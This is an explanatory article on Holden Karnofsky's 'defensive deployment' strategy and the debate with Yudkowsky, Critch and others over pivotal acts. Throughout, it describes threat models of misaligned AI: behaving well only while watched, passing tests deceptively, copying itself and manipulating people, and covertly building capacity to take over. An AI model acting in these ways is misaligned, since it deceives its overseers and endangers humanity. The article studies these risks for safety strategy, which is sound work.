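# Defensive deployment: Holden Karnofsky's proposal to use aligned AI against dangerous AI

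## What is defensive deployment, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Defensive deployment is a strategy for companies and governments that build advanced AI. The developer holds an AI system back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then quickly puts it to use so that it helps prevent harm from AI that less careful developers build. The name comes from Holden Karnofsky's essay *Racing through a minefield*, published on his blog, Cold Takes, on December 22, 2022.

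The strategy requires a company both to make its AI systems safe and to deploy them. A company would break with it by releasing a powerful system early, intending to fix its faults later, or by keeping a safe system in the lab, where it would do nothing about anyone else's AI. The proposal therefore calls for "deploying them with urgency once they are safe". Deployment here includes selling a product, giving one away, working with a government, and running the system inside the company on safety research.

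Defensive deployment is a partial answer to what Karnofsky calls the deployment problem, the question of what a developer should do when it is close to very powerful AI and both haste and delay could end in disaster. He assumes that AI able to automate nearly everything people do to advance science and technology ("transformative AI") could arrive this century. He also assumes that such AI could be misaligned, meaning it pursues dangerous aims of its own, and that avoiding this could take a good deal of extra effort. Finally, he assumes that it could be hard to tell whether a system is misaligned. Developers can train away the bad behavior they see, but in doing so they may teach the system to behave well only while people can stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned what his daughters were like only once he had given them his power.

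The argument seems to depend heavily on the premise that dangerous aims in an AI system are hard to detect. If anyone could easily check for them, most developers would have little reason to release a dangerous system, since it would threaten them too. Karnofsky still expects some to race ahead even if they believe the danger is real, because they could gain so much money and power.

Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and later co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's biography, *Holden Karnofsky*. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, in Fortune). He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching its safeguards to its models' abilities.

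Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founded the company before he wrote the 2022 posts. He has disclosed this, along with a financial interest through her in both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. He has also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that she has pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge is not legally binding. The interest is relevant because defensive deployment gives a careful AI company a reason to build and release powerful systems, and parts of the argument depend on a developer's judgment of its own caution.

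### Magma's predicament

Defensive deployment grew out of nearcasting, a method Karnofsky proposed in *AI strategy nearcasting* on August 25, 2022, four months before the name "defensive deployment" appeared. He had found AI strategy difficult because many actions that would help if AI develops in one way would do harm if it develops in another, and because it is hard to say much about a technology that may be decades away. A nearcast gets around this by assuming that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asking what people should do. It is modeled on the "nowcast" in election forecasting, an estimate of who would win if the vote were held today.

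One argument for nearcasting is that its assumptions fit best if AI comes soon, which is also when people would have the least time to think once events begin. Karnofsky grants that people may be quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some ways in hindsight.

His own nearcast centers on Magma, a fictional AI company he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had analyzed how ordinary training methods could produce AI that tries to seize control from humanity. Magma trains its AI on a wide range of tasks by rewarding behavior that people approve of, and it has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It can also work on safety for an extra six months to two years before there is much chance that a competitor deploys something comparable, because it has better funding, talent and algorithms or because its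 closest rivals are about as careful as it is.

A later post on the deployment problem adds a fictional International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name alludes to the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI, and censures the dangerous ones or shuts them down. Karnofsky mostly imagines its power as informal, with the agency attracting leading experts and governments following its recommendations by default. He considered IAIA more speculative than Magma because nothing like it existed.

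Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are both "good actors", which means that they both intend to do what they can for humanity and actually do it, and that each sees the other this way. He calls the setup rosy and defends it as a way to bring out as many strategies as possible. But the scenario takes two difficult things for granted: that the leading developer is careful and that it has time to spare. It also assumes that the world still looks much like today's a year before transformative AI, which would require very fast change. Karnofsky says this is a key way in which reality will probably differ from his story.

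Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 29, 2022) describes Magma's choice in full. Suppose the company trains its systems and uses them to make money or cure cancer. The action risk is that it has unknowingly trained them to pursue a goal nobody intended, and that they will disempower humanity once they can find a way. Karnofsky thinks free internet access might be enough for a misaligned system to do this, since it could exploit security holes, copy itself until its numbers rival the human population, and manipulate people into helping it.

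If Magma's leaders instead decide not to build anything so dangerous, someone else may build it anyway. This is inaction risk, and it is arguably the larger of the two, since a company willing to deploy when Magma is not may well be less careful. Magma's goal should therefore be to lower the odds that less cautious actors cause a catastrophe, without causing one with its own systems. Karnofsky says many others had already reached this goal in similar discussions.

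Karnofsky places so much importance on safe and powerful AI because it could ease the choice between action risk and inaction risk. For a developer that has only dangerous systems, lowering one risk mostly means raising the other. With a safe system, the developer can reduce inaction risk while adding much less action risk, provided it is right that the system is safe.

### From "hardening" to defensive deployment

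The August 29 post already contains the core of the idea, under the heading "Defense/deterrence/'hardening'". Karnofsky suggests that if aligned AI systems were at work throughout the economy, misaligned systems of similar ability would have a harder time causing trouble, for instance because the aligned ones would have found and fixed the software flaws that an attacker needs. For this to work, the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind the effort to keep them safe, must be at least as powerful in total as the less safe systems that others might deploy. That requirement will rise as others improve their systems. Hardening would hold inaction risk down for a while, and Magma would use that time to build a stronger system that is still safe, a cycle that could repeat many times.

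Hardening was one of five uses for safe AI in that post. The others were alignment research, help with coordination between companies and governments, technology for enforcing regulations, and strategic advice. Karnofsky thought some of these could reduce the risk more decisively than hardening.

The longer post on the deployment problem again uses the phrase "defense/deterrence/hardening" and applies the idea to the period after Magma has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, while less cautious actors could still deploy misaligned ones. Karnofsky argues that in this period Magma and IAIA should both work to deploy AI that makes others less likely to cause a catastrophe. This is defensive deployment, though the post doesn't use that term. The term seems to date from the December essay, which Karnofsky presents as a distillation of the longer post.

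The idea had also broadened by then. In August, hardening and alignment research were separate uses of safe AI. In December, Karnofsky put both under defensive deployment, along with AI help for security, monitoring and deals between developers. A critic of defensive deployment therefore has to address more than hardening. Someone who doubts that widely used safe AI would blunt an attack could still favor using it urgently for the safety research it might do.

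Karnofsky says the August post draws heavily on conversations with Cotra, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, and Shulman has long written on the risks of advanced AI. Both also commented on drafts of the post about the deployment problem.

### The race through a minefield

In the December essay, Karnofsky extends Magma's predicament to many developers, whom he compares to racers in a minefield. Each hopes to stay ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine, and a single mine could endanger them all. He divides the racers into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. His basic hope is that the cautious actors together will always have the power to "contain" the incautious ones, either by preventing the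 deployment of misaligned AI or by preventing misaligned AI that is already deployed from causing a catastrophe.

Containing dangerous AI probably requires cautious actors to have powerful AI themselves. If they stopped developing it, incautious actors would likely end up with the stronger systems. Cautious actors therefore have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but not so fast that they cause the disaster themselves. Karnofsky finds this nerve-wracking even on fairly optimistic assumptions. If making a powerful system safe took only about 10% more effort than making a dangerous one, a large number of developers would still each have to put in that extra effort. A later piece, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, restates the hope as safe actors teaming up until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them.

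Sorting developers into two groups is a convenient simplification. Karnofsky leaves open how Magma and IAIA would decide who is cautious enough, and most developers would probably say that they are.

He recommends six kinds of action to the cautious:

- Alignment, or charting a safe path through the mines. Developers put great effort into making their own AI safe. They might build limited systems that lack ambitious aims, set AI systems to supervise and criticize one another, or learn to read a system's internal states.
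- Threat assessment, or alerting others to the mines. Developers measure how dangerous AI is and demonstrate it, if necessary by deliberately training systems to show dangerous patterns while keeping them too weak to do serious harm.
- Avoiding races. Two companies may both want to go slowly and yet hurry because each fears the other. A deal could free them, anything from shared safety research to a merger, although they would have to design it with antitrust law in mind.
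- Selective information sharing. Safety techniques should spread widely. A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, should not spread at all, and some findings should go only to trusted parties.
- Global monitoring, or noticing who is about to step on a mine and stopping them. Karnofsky imagines companies first binding themselves to safety tests, with regulation and treaties following. In a dire case governments might treat a dangerous AI project as the United States treats signs of a foreign nuclear weapons program, with responses that range from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks or military force.
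- Defensive deployment, or staying ahead in the race.

Defensive deployment depends on every measure above it in the list. Unless alignment work has succeeded, at least for the system being deployed, urgent deployment only brings the disaster forward. Threat assessment would tell a developer when that urgency is warranted. A deal with a rival allows more time for the restraint that has to come first. Security protects the developer's lead, because anyone who steals a model's weights in effect has the model, and may be much less careful with it than its builders. Monitoring has to deal with the projects that would do catastrophic damage even in a world full of safe AI.

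Once AI can do a good part of what people do, safe systems could in turn take on some of the alignment research, produce demonstrations of danger, check whether the parties to a deal are keeping to it, patch security holes, and search for hidden projects. Karnofsky hopes for a self-reinforcing cycle in which safe systems gain wide use and large resources because people trust them, and cautious developers use them to build the next generation and stay ahead. The cycle could fail, because alignment methods that work on one generation may work less well on a stronger one.

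Karnofsky does not expect ordinary commerce to supply most of the six. Making a system safe enough to sell could take far less effort than making it robustly safe, and few businesses need security that can withstand a determined state. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to release their products quickly, so the urgent half of defensive deployment is the part of the list that a developer is most likely to carry out whether or not the conditions for it hold. Karnofsky distinguishes his position from the view that companies should release AI applications as fast and as widely as possible, and he wants AI companies to have boards and executives capable of turning down a profitable release.

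## How would safe AI provide protection, and when should it be deployed?

Some of the five uses for safe AI that Karnofsky listed in August 2022 require Magma to release its systems widely, while Magma could pursue others internally.

### Five uses for a safe system

Hardening requires the widest release of safe AI. Besides using its AI to patch software flaws, Magma could supply companies and governments with tools to detect signs of dangerous activity by misaligned AI or by people misusing AI. In an economy full of safe systems, a misaligned system seeking power would also have to compete with them for money, influence and perhaps the means to manufacture weapons. Karnofsky thinks this would lower its odds of success and so make it less likely to try. The competition could also reduce the profits from releasing an unsafe system, which might deter a developer who does not care about the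 danger.

The economic argument seems weakest against a misaligned system that people already trust. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggested that such a system's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and to misbehave only once it was writing nearly everyone's code. Its owners would consider it safe, so it would not have to compete with the safe systems.

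Alignment research could lower both risks Magma faces. Safe AI speeds up research on making stronger AI safe, so Magma becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe with its next system. Magma can then share its methods with competitors, which makes their systems less likely to cause one. Karnofsky thinks a big enough success could effectively eliminate the danger from Magma's own systems and substantially reduce the danger from everyone else's. But competitors have to use the methods, and they probably won't voluntarily adopt ones that slow training or weaken their products. The international agency in his scenario might deal with this by requiring developers to do at least as well on alignment tests as they would with the best known methods.

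Safe AI might also help companies and governments coordinate. They have trouble checking on one another, partly because companies are reluctant to give rivals access to their computers. Safe AI could help design monitoring that catches risky behavior while protecting trade secrets and privacy as far as possible, or it could do the monitoring itself and pass on only the relevant information. It could also demonstrate the conditions under which AI becomes misaligned, which would give skeptical developers a reason to join an agreement.

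Karnofsky considers enforcement against those who won't join. Magma would work with a government or an international body, ideally one with regulations already in place, and its AI would help that partner detect violations, accumulate resources, improve the rules and argue for them, and develop military applications. The aim would be to prevent dangerous deployments anywhere in the world. Karnofsky says this use "brings many concerns of its own". An obvious one is that a government could use the same power for other purposes. He expects that some governments may try to seize power with advanced technology even after the danger of misaligned AI has passed.

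Finally, Magma could ask its AI for advice on better plans, such as a proposal for global governance with arguments strong enough to slow every developer down. It would need to know that the AI was being honest. Karnofsky would settle for truthful answers to fairly simple questions, such as whether a particular person would be safe, well informed and free from unusual manipulation if Magma followed the plan. Even this much honesty is hard to train for, because a system that learns to satisfy human judges may learn to give answers that only look honest.

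A system used for research or advice can stay inside the company, where staff can check its work and limit its access, but hardening means using copies in other people's software and businesses. The same system could therefore be safe enough for one use and too dangerous for another, so a developer would do better to judge the safety of each use separately.

### The compounding loop

Karnofsky hopes for a loop in which wide use of each safe system helps pay for the next, and Magma releases each one before less careful developers have anything comparable. Magma's lead grows only if the extra resources it gains from being trusted are worth more than the time and money it spends on safety.

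Karnofsky's condition is that the safe side be at least as powerful in total as the unsafe side, so no single careful company has to stay ahead of everyone. But the careful companies could lose their advantage if dangerous developers invested more, and an advantage in total power would not be enough if attacking turned out to be much easier than defending.

Another weakness of the loop is that its commercial half would work just as well for a system that only seemed safe. Customers would adopt that system for the same reasons, and its developer would receive the same resources to build the next one. If Karnofsky is right that a misaligned system might behave perfectly until it was powerful enough to act, then wide adoption is weak evidence that the loop is making the world safer.

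Wide release also gives people who want to do harm access to aligned systems. Karnofsky called this topic relatively unexplored and suggested two precautions. Developers could keep their systems mostly in places with proper oversight, under governments that would not use them for totalitarian ends. They could also train the systems to refuse dangerous requests. After talking to one AI researcher, he thought this training might be fairly easy to do but also fairly easy for someone else to undo.

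### Success without dignity

Magma's story depends on a careful leader with time to spare. In 2023, Karnofsky described a much less demanding scenario, which he called "success without dignity". He assumed that the field working to prevent an AI takeover would gain essentially no more people or influence and make no very surprising discoveries. He still put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%.

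In this scenario, AI of roughly human ability turns out, by luck, to be easy to align. Karnofsky thought it plausible that alignment would be this easy, but also that it would be extremely hard. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing might already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that. Deceiving its supervisors might also be too difficult to be worthwhile, at least if they ran basic checks. Safe systems would then be cheap to make, and most developers would end up with them without trying especially hard.

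Aligned AIs would therefore greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and could do an enormous amount of work. They might find a cheap alignment method that still works on much stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards. They might also become so good at patching software that defenders gain an advantage over hackers. Any of these could keep misaligned AI rare, and people and aligned AIs could use their greater numbers to keep it rare. In this scenario, companies deploy most aligned AIs in the ordinary course of business, and careful companies improve the odds of a good outcome even if they aren't in the lead.

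Karnofsky discusses three reasons to think this hopeless. AI might pass human ability so quickly that the easy period is too short to use, human-level ability might tend to come with dangerous ambitions, or a small number of misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe anyway. He thought each less than 50% likely, but the chance that at least one is true could still be high. If each had an independent 40% chance of being true, and any one were enough to ruin the scenario, the chance of avoiding all three would be only about 22%.

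Karnofsky has since become more hopeful about the outcome, though not about how people are handling AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he rated humanity's performance close to 0 out of 10 but put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50, even if people stay reckless. He thought early systems might be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power, and that even a few months of access to human-level AI could yield millions of person-years of work.

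### When should a developer deploy?

In a footnote to the December 2022 essay, Karnofsky writes that, in theory, a developer should deploy a system if not deploying it is riskier than deploying it. He adds that this depends on things that are hard to assess, including how safe the system is, how dangerous other developers' systems are, and how soon those will arrive. He also warns that developers will easily be biased toward thinking that their own systems are safer than everyone else's and that they should deploy them.

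Karnofsky attaches no numbers to the rule, so the ones that follow are only an illustration and not his. Suppose other developers will cause a catastrophe with probability 20% if a company waits, and 12% if it deploys its system and the system gives some protection. Let *r* be the probability that the company's own system causes a catastrophe. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk after deployment is:

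1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − 0.12) = 0.12 + 0.88*r*

Deploying reduces risk only if this total is below 0.20, which means that *r* must be below (0.20 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 9%. If *r* is 5%, the total risk is 16.4%, so the company should deploy. But if the company believes *r* is 5% and it is actually 15%, deploying raises the total risk from 20% to 25.2%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much protection the system gives. If deployment lowered the risk from others only to 18%, the company's own risk would have to be below about 2.4%. A developer that correctly estimates its own system's risk can therefore still make the wrong deployment decision if it expects too much from hardening.

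A company applying the rule should also consider deploying later, not just now or never. Suppose the company's own risk is 8%. Deploying now gives a total risk of about 19%, slightly better than never deploying. But if another six months of testing would lower the company's own risk to 3%, with a 2% chance that someone else causes a catastrophe in the meantime, the total would be about 16.3%, assuming everything else stayed the same. The company should then wait. The case for urgency depends on how much risk each month of delay adds compared with how much it removes.

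Anthropic's experience suggests that the bias Karnofsky warned about is a practical problem. Under the company's earlier safety policy, finding that a model had passed one of the higher capability thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy that replaced it in February 2026, says this created an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those thresholds. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said at the time that he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

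He also described a wide gray zone in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections, mainly against people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. That risk may well be easier to study than hidden aims in an AI system. A company in this gray zone could not say with confidence whether its own risk figure was 5% or 15%.

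### Whose system should it be?

Errors matter more when several developers apply the rule separately. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a system too dangerous to deploy, and that each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. The chance that at least one of them deploys is then about 67%. This can happen even if none of the companies is biased, because the one that most underestimates the danger is the one that deploys.

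Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, who wrote a detailed response to the August 2022 post, suggest that it could help with this if leading developers agreed in advance to deploy the most aligned system any of them had built. They point out that alignment depends partly on luck, such as which line of research a company happened to pursue, so the company that spends the most on safety may not end up with the safest AI.

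In their example, one company has a 10% chance of building an AI that fully shares human values, and another has a 4% chance. The first company tests its finished system. The example assumes that in more than half of the possible cases, the tests lower the company's estimate to below 4%. It should then prefer to let the other company try. This can happen despite the first company's better initial odds because a few very good test results can balance many disappointing ones. In a separate toy model, where the second company puts in three-quarters of the first one's resources, they find about a 30% chance that the first should let the second try.

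Lifland and Siegmann think Karnofsky probably agrees with this in substance, since he also wants developers to cooperate. They grant that it might not be feasible if it made careless companies much more likely to speed up. A company would also have to give up the prestige of deploying first, so they suggest making it more prestigious to hold back a dangerous model. The arrangement needs tests that can reliably compare systems from different companies, and such tests are difficult to create if a misaligned system can behave well during testing.

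They are less confident than Karnofsky that developers can discourage deception. He had argued that even a small chance of catching it could greatly lower the returns to deception. They reply that supervisors might believe they catch half of some kind of bad behavior when they catch only 5%, and so set the penalty far too low. If supervisors made the penalty extreme instead, they would sometimes punish good behavior by mistake, and the AI might stop doing anything useful.

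The two also separately estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an AI-caused existential catastrophe, given its careful leadership and its lead of at least six months. Lifland said 25% and Siegmann said 56%. They expected that a few months of full-time thinking could move these estimates to anywhere from 10% to 50% for Lifland and from 42% to 78% for Siegmann. The estimates differ partly because Siegmann thought there was a fair chance, somewhere between 10% and 60%, that AI would do what its developers intend by default. Lifland thought success would mostly require new theoretical insights found with the help of AI, and doubted that Magma could keep the danger low for very many years while it looked for them. These are guesses by two people, but Lifland's shows that someone can accept Karnofsky's favorable setup and still expect Magma to fail.

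### Does the idea license racing?

Defensive deployment gives a company that thinks it is careful a reason to build powerful AI quickly. Its rivals may respond by speeding up, and some of them may think they are the careful ones. Karnofsky acknowledged part of this problem in his 2023 playbook for reducing AI risk. He wrote that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can nearly always argue that it must move fast and raise money now so that it can do good later. He saw no foolproof way to decide whether to trust a company's leaders, and called helping AI companies the riskiest of the four kinds of work he recommended.

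He still defended it, arguing that most of the people pushing AI forward did not believe in the danger or did not care about it, so they would carry on regardless of what worried people did. A careful company could earn money for safety research and develop practices that others might copy. With a lead of several months, it could use early human-level AI to work on alignment. It could also avoid speeding up the field much by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had.

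By 2025 he based his argument mainly on how rivals would behave. In the 80,000 Hours interview he rejected the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer to slow down but fears being the only one to do so. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, its rivals would think, "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning". He expected that if everyone who shared his views stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, mostly because the companies would lose talented staff. He would like AI to progress more slowly, but thought slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

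This seems a reasonable answer to people who want careful companies to quit, but it is less convincing against the worry that those companies' products speed up their rivals. A rival that wouldn't slow down if Anthropic left might still speed up when Anthropic releases something better. The 2023 argument addressed this by having the careful company stay behind the most advanced releases, but in 2025 Karnofsky described Anthropic as a full participant in the race and said many people thought it had the best models in the world. He offered no direct evidence about the motives of Anthropic's rivals, and he told the interviewer that he was not a neutral party.

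The same reasoning shaped company policy in 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Karnofsky said the biggest change was to move away from an implied promise that the company would pause on its own if it could not keep risks low. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main argument was that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Karnofsky said that if the company ever goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must publish a comparison of its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', and explain what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is fairly close to his deployment rule, but it also requires the company to show its reasoning.

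Karnofsky did not want Anthropic to go ahead with such a system if an industry-wide pause looked possible, and he could imagine cases where the company should pause alone to raise the alarm. But he opposed promising this in advance, because he thought companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

If he is right about those companies, a voluntary agreement would not be enough, because some developers would refuse to sign it or would break it. Karnofsky accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get risk down to a low level without government policy playing an important part. Some critics of the 2026 change thought he accepted the lack of political support for a pause too readily. They argued that a leading AI company can help create that support by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

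## How does defensive deployment differ from a pivotal act?

Karnofsky hopes that many careful developers, each making the world somewhat safer, can together hold off a catastrophe for as long as necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the risk from misaligned AI, thinks such gradual protection will fail and that someone has to carry out a pivotal act, a single action large enough to move the world off the path to catastrophe.

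Yudkowsky defines "pivotal act" more strictly than most people use it. In a 2015 Arbital article, which the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes, he reserved the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He guarded the definition because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever they were already working on. An AI that could only tell whether a mathematical statement has a proof would not qualify. It would advance mathematics, which might help alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many. An AI that could copy human researchers' minds onto computers would qualify, because nobody else would be making such copies, and the copies could spend decades or centuries on alignment without rushing.

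Most of defensive deployment falls short of this standard. A safe system that patches software or helps with alignment research adds to many other people's efforts, which is the kind of contribution Yudkowsky wanted to exclude. This is a problem for Karnofsky only if such contributions can't add up to safety, and commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about that. One compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Another replied that AI is too new for general rules about complex systems to be much use, and that it will destroy the world unless somebody deliberately does something big. The power plant comparison seems to assume that when one layer fails, there is still time for the next one to work, which might not be true of a fast-moving AI.

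### The argument against weak acts

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky begins with how much power it would take to stop everyone else in the world from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some people had hoped for a "pivotal weak act", in which a developer does this with an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answers that if a weak AI could do it, people could probably already do it without one. Andrew Critch quotes Yudkowsky's main passages on the subject in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

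Developers can't carry out a pivotal act now because other people, who are about as capable, don't want them to. A developer would therefore need an AI that can find ways to win that its builders could not have found. But an AI that capable would no longer be too weak to be dangerous.

Milder measures leave the next developer free to carry on. Yudkowsky's example is a plan to improve public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. If someone stopped Facebook, an open-source project might do it a year later. Burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, would stop these developers. Yudkowsky later said he chose the GPU example to be frank about how scary pivotal acts are. Critch was not entirely sure whether Yudkowsky meant to recommend that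 developers plan to burn GPUs.

If the argument is sound, it also counts against defensive deployment. A company that deploys defensively needs a system safe enough to release and strong enough to keep the next developer from causing a catastrophe. A system that is safe only because it is weak can't prevent that catastrophe. A stronger system has to be safe because it is aligned, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect developers to align one in time.

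Karnofsky can accept much of this, since his proposal never relied on the aligned systems being weak. He wants them to have roughly human ability, and he asks them to do less than a pivotal act would require. If they can make sure that dangerous AI fails when it attacks, nobody has to stop every other project from building it.

Yudkowsky's argument also seems to underrate what a large amount of ordinary work could do. People already know how to find and fix software flaws, but they don't have time to fix them all. Millions of AI copies might do this work even if none were cleverer than its supervisors. So a system could be useful for defense without the superhuman strategic ability that worries Yudkowsky. It is much less clear that more secure software would be enough against an AI that does have that ability.

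### Critch's alternative

Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody can make one institution both safe and powerful enough to stop all the others. He concludes that no institution should try. Earlier in 2022, he had argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that even planning a pivotal act does harm.

A lab that means to burn everyone else's GPUs will frighten its rivals, who may expect it to destroy the world by mistake. They will then be more desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The lab also has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders. Critch thinks a chief executive should find such employees unnerving, because one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AI against the company for some greater good. He thinks these side effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent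 it from happening.

Critch still thinks humanity needs to make a large change of course, but he wants many companies and states to each carry out part of it, which he calls a pivotal process. He thinks this would be safer than a pivotal act because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would have to worry that one lab was about to do that alone. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, since it would require solving many coordination problems.

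Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is far more secure, and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses is ready to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies and governments separately designed the emitters, built them and installed them in different countries. Critch sets aside whether the system would be enough to make the world safe.

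Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less scary than his own only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it, and how anyone could be sure the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He argued that nobody could tell whether the plan was milder than burning GPUs until Critch filled in such details.

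Other readers raised practical objections to the emitters. One thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still depend on explosives, so a false alarm would amount to firing a missile, possibly into China or Russia. Another argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be complex and take in a lot of outside data, and that a capable AI could probably hack it.

The reply works well against the immune system, because dividing the job among many institutions changes who uses the force but not how much the plan needs. It is weaker against Critch's point about intentions, because a lab's plans can frighten its rivals even if every alternative would also involve force eventually. And one half of his example, the more secure internet, needs very little force and is much the same as Karnofsky's hardening.

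### Where Karnofsky stands

In his 2023 playbook, Karnofsky wrote that people often discuss the deployment problem in terms of pivotal acts, but that this is "not my preferred framing". He thinks things could go well without an identifiable pivotal act. This puts him closer to Critch than to Yudkowsky, though he envisions a repeated cycle rather than a finished arrangement like the immune system.

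| | Pivotal act | Defensive deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Usually one AI project | Many careful companies, along with governments and perhaps an international agency |
| Speed | One action, completed before rivals can build their own AGI | Repeated deployments, possibly over years |
| Legality | Illegal almost everywhere if it resembles burning GPUs | Mostly ordinary business, research and regulation |
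| Finality | Ends the danger, or holds it off for as long as alignment takes | Holds the danger off until stronger AI arrives |
| Power the AI needs | Enough to stop every other project | Enough for all the safe systems together to match the unsafe ones |

Defensive deployment looks better on most of these counts, but its lack of finality is a serious weakness. If careful developers had, for illustration, a 95% chance of containing dangerous AI each year, their chance of containing it for ten years would be only about 60%. Karnofsky's proposal therefore needs the yearly risk to fall, either because safe AI finds better alignment methods or because governments set standards that most developers follow. A pivotal act needs to work only once, but if the AI that carries it out is misaligned, there may be no second chance.

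The two ideas also have different end points. Karnofsky wants advanced technology to be safe and widely available, with the same governments mostly still in charge of the same populations. He thinks improving on those governments is a task for the whole world, not for an AI company. A project that had just destroyed every rival's computers would find it hard to leave the world's political arrangements as they were.

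### Drastic measures

Karnofsky does not rule out force. His post on the deployment problem covers the case where Magma and the international agency conclude that dangerous AI has to be suppressed everywhere and that milder measures can't do it. The agency might then call on governments to suppress AI development or deployment by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. Magma could argue for the same, though presumably with less influence. Karnofsky points out that governments have suppressed dangerous technologies before, including chemical and biological weapons and the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer.

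Safe AI could help governments do this by developing advanced surveillance, weapons and methods of persuasion. Karnofsky also speculates that AI chips could have built-in features that let other parties monitor them or even shut them down. If governments required such features and used them against every dangerous project, they would achieve by law much of what Yudkowsky's GPU burning would achieve by force.

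Karnofsky worries about how governments would react to a request for drastic action. They might decide to deploy the most advanced AI they can before their rivals do. So he thinks whoever approaches a government should already know it well.

Karnofsky can imagine a case where Magma and the agency should support deploying AI that carries a real risk of catastrophic misalignment, because other developers are about to deploy something even more dangerous. He calls this a "true last resort" and wants a high bar for it, because of the bias he warned about when discussing his deployment rule. That rule allows such a deployment in principle, since it doesn't require the risk of deploying to be small.

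Defensive deployment differs from a pivotal act partly in when it uses force. Karnofsky starts with milder measures and keeps force in reserve, while Yudkowsky starts with forceful action because he expects everything milder to fail. If Yudkowsky is right that milder measures would fail, Karnofsky's plan soon turns into something close to a pivotal act. Governments would still back it, which would probably make it more legitimate than an attack by a single lab, but possibly also slower and more likely to start a war.

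### Would aligned AI be enough?

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the technical problem but still thinks the spread of aligned AI could end in disaster. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders rather than pursue the good of humanity, partly because this seems easier and partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. He also doubts the first AGI will carry out a pivotal act. If AI progress is fairly gradual, an early AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then monitor the world for new ones. That could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people giving the orders might not dare to try.

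More and more people would then control AGIs that can improve themselves. Herd argues that one of these people will eventually tell an AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself far more intelligent and work out how to take over. Hardening computer networks would not help much against an AGI that had moved its work underground or off the planet. Whoever attacked first would probably win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. He notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but only nine countries have them.

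This objection differs from Yudkowsky's because it applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. Defensive deployment mainly addresses misaligned AI, though Karnofsky does foresee a later period when several powers might make credible attempts at permanent world domination. Herd thinks that period could arrive quickly and go badly.

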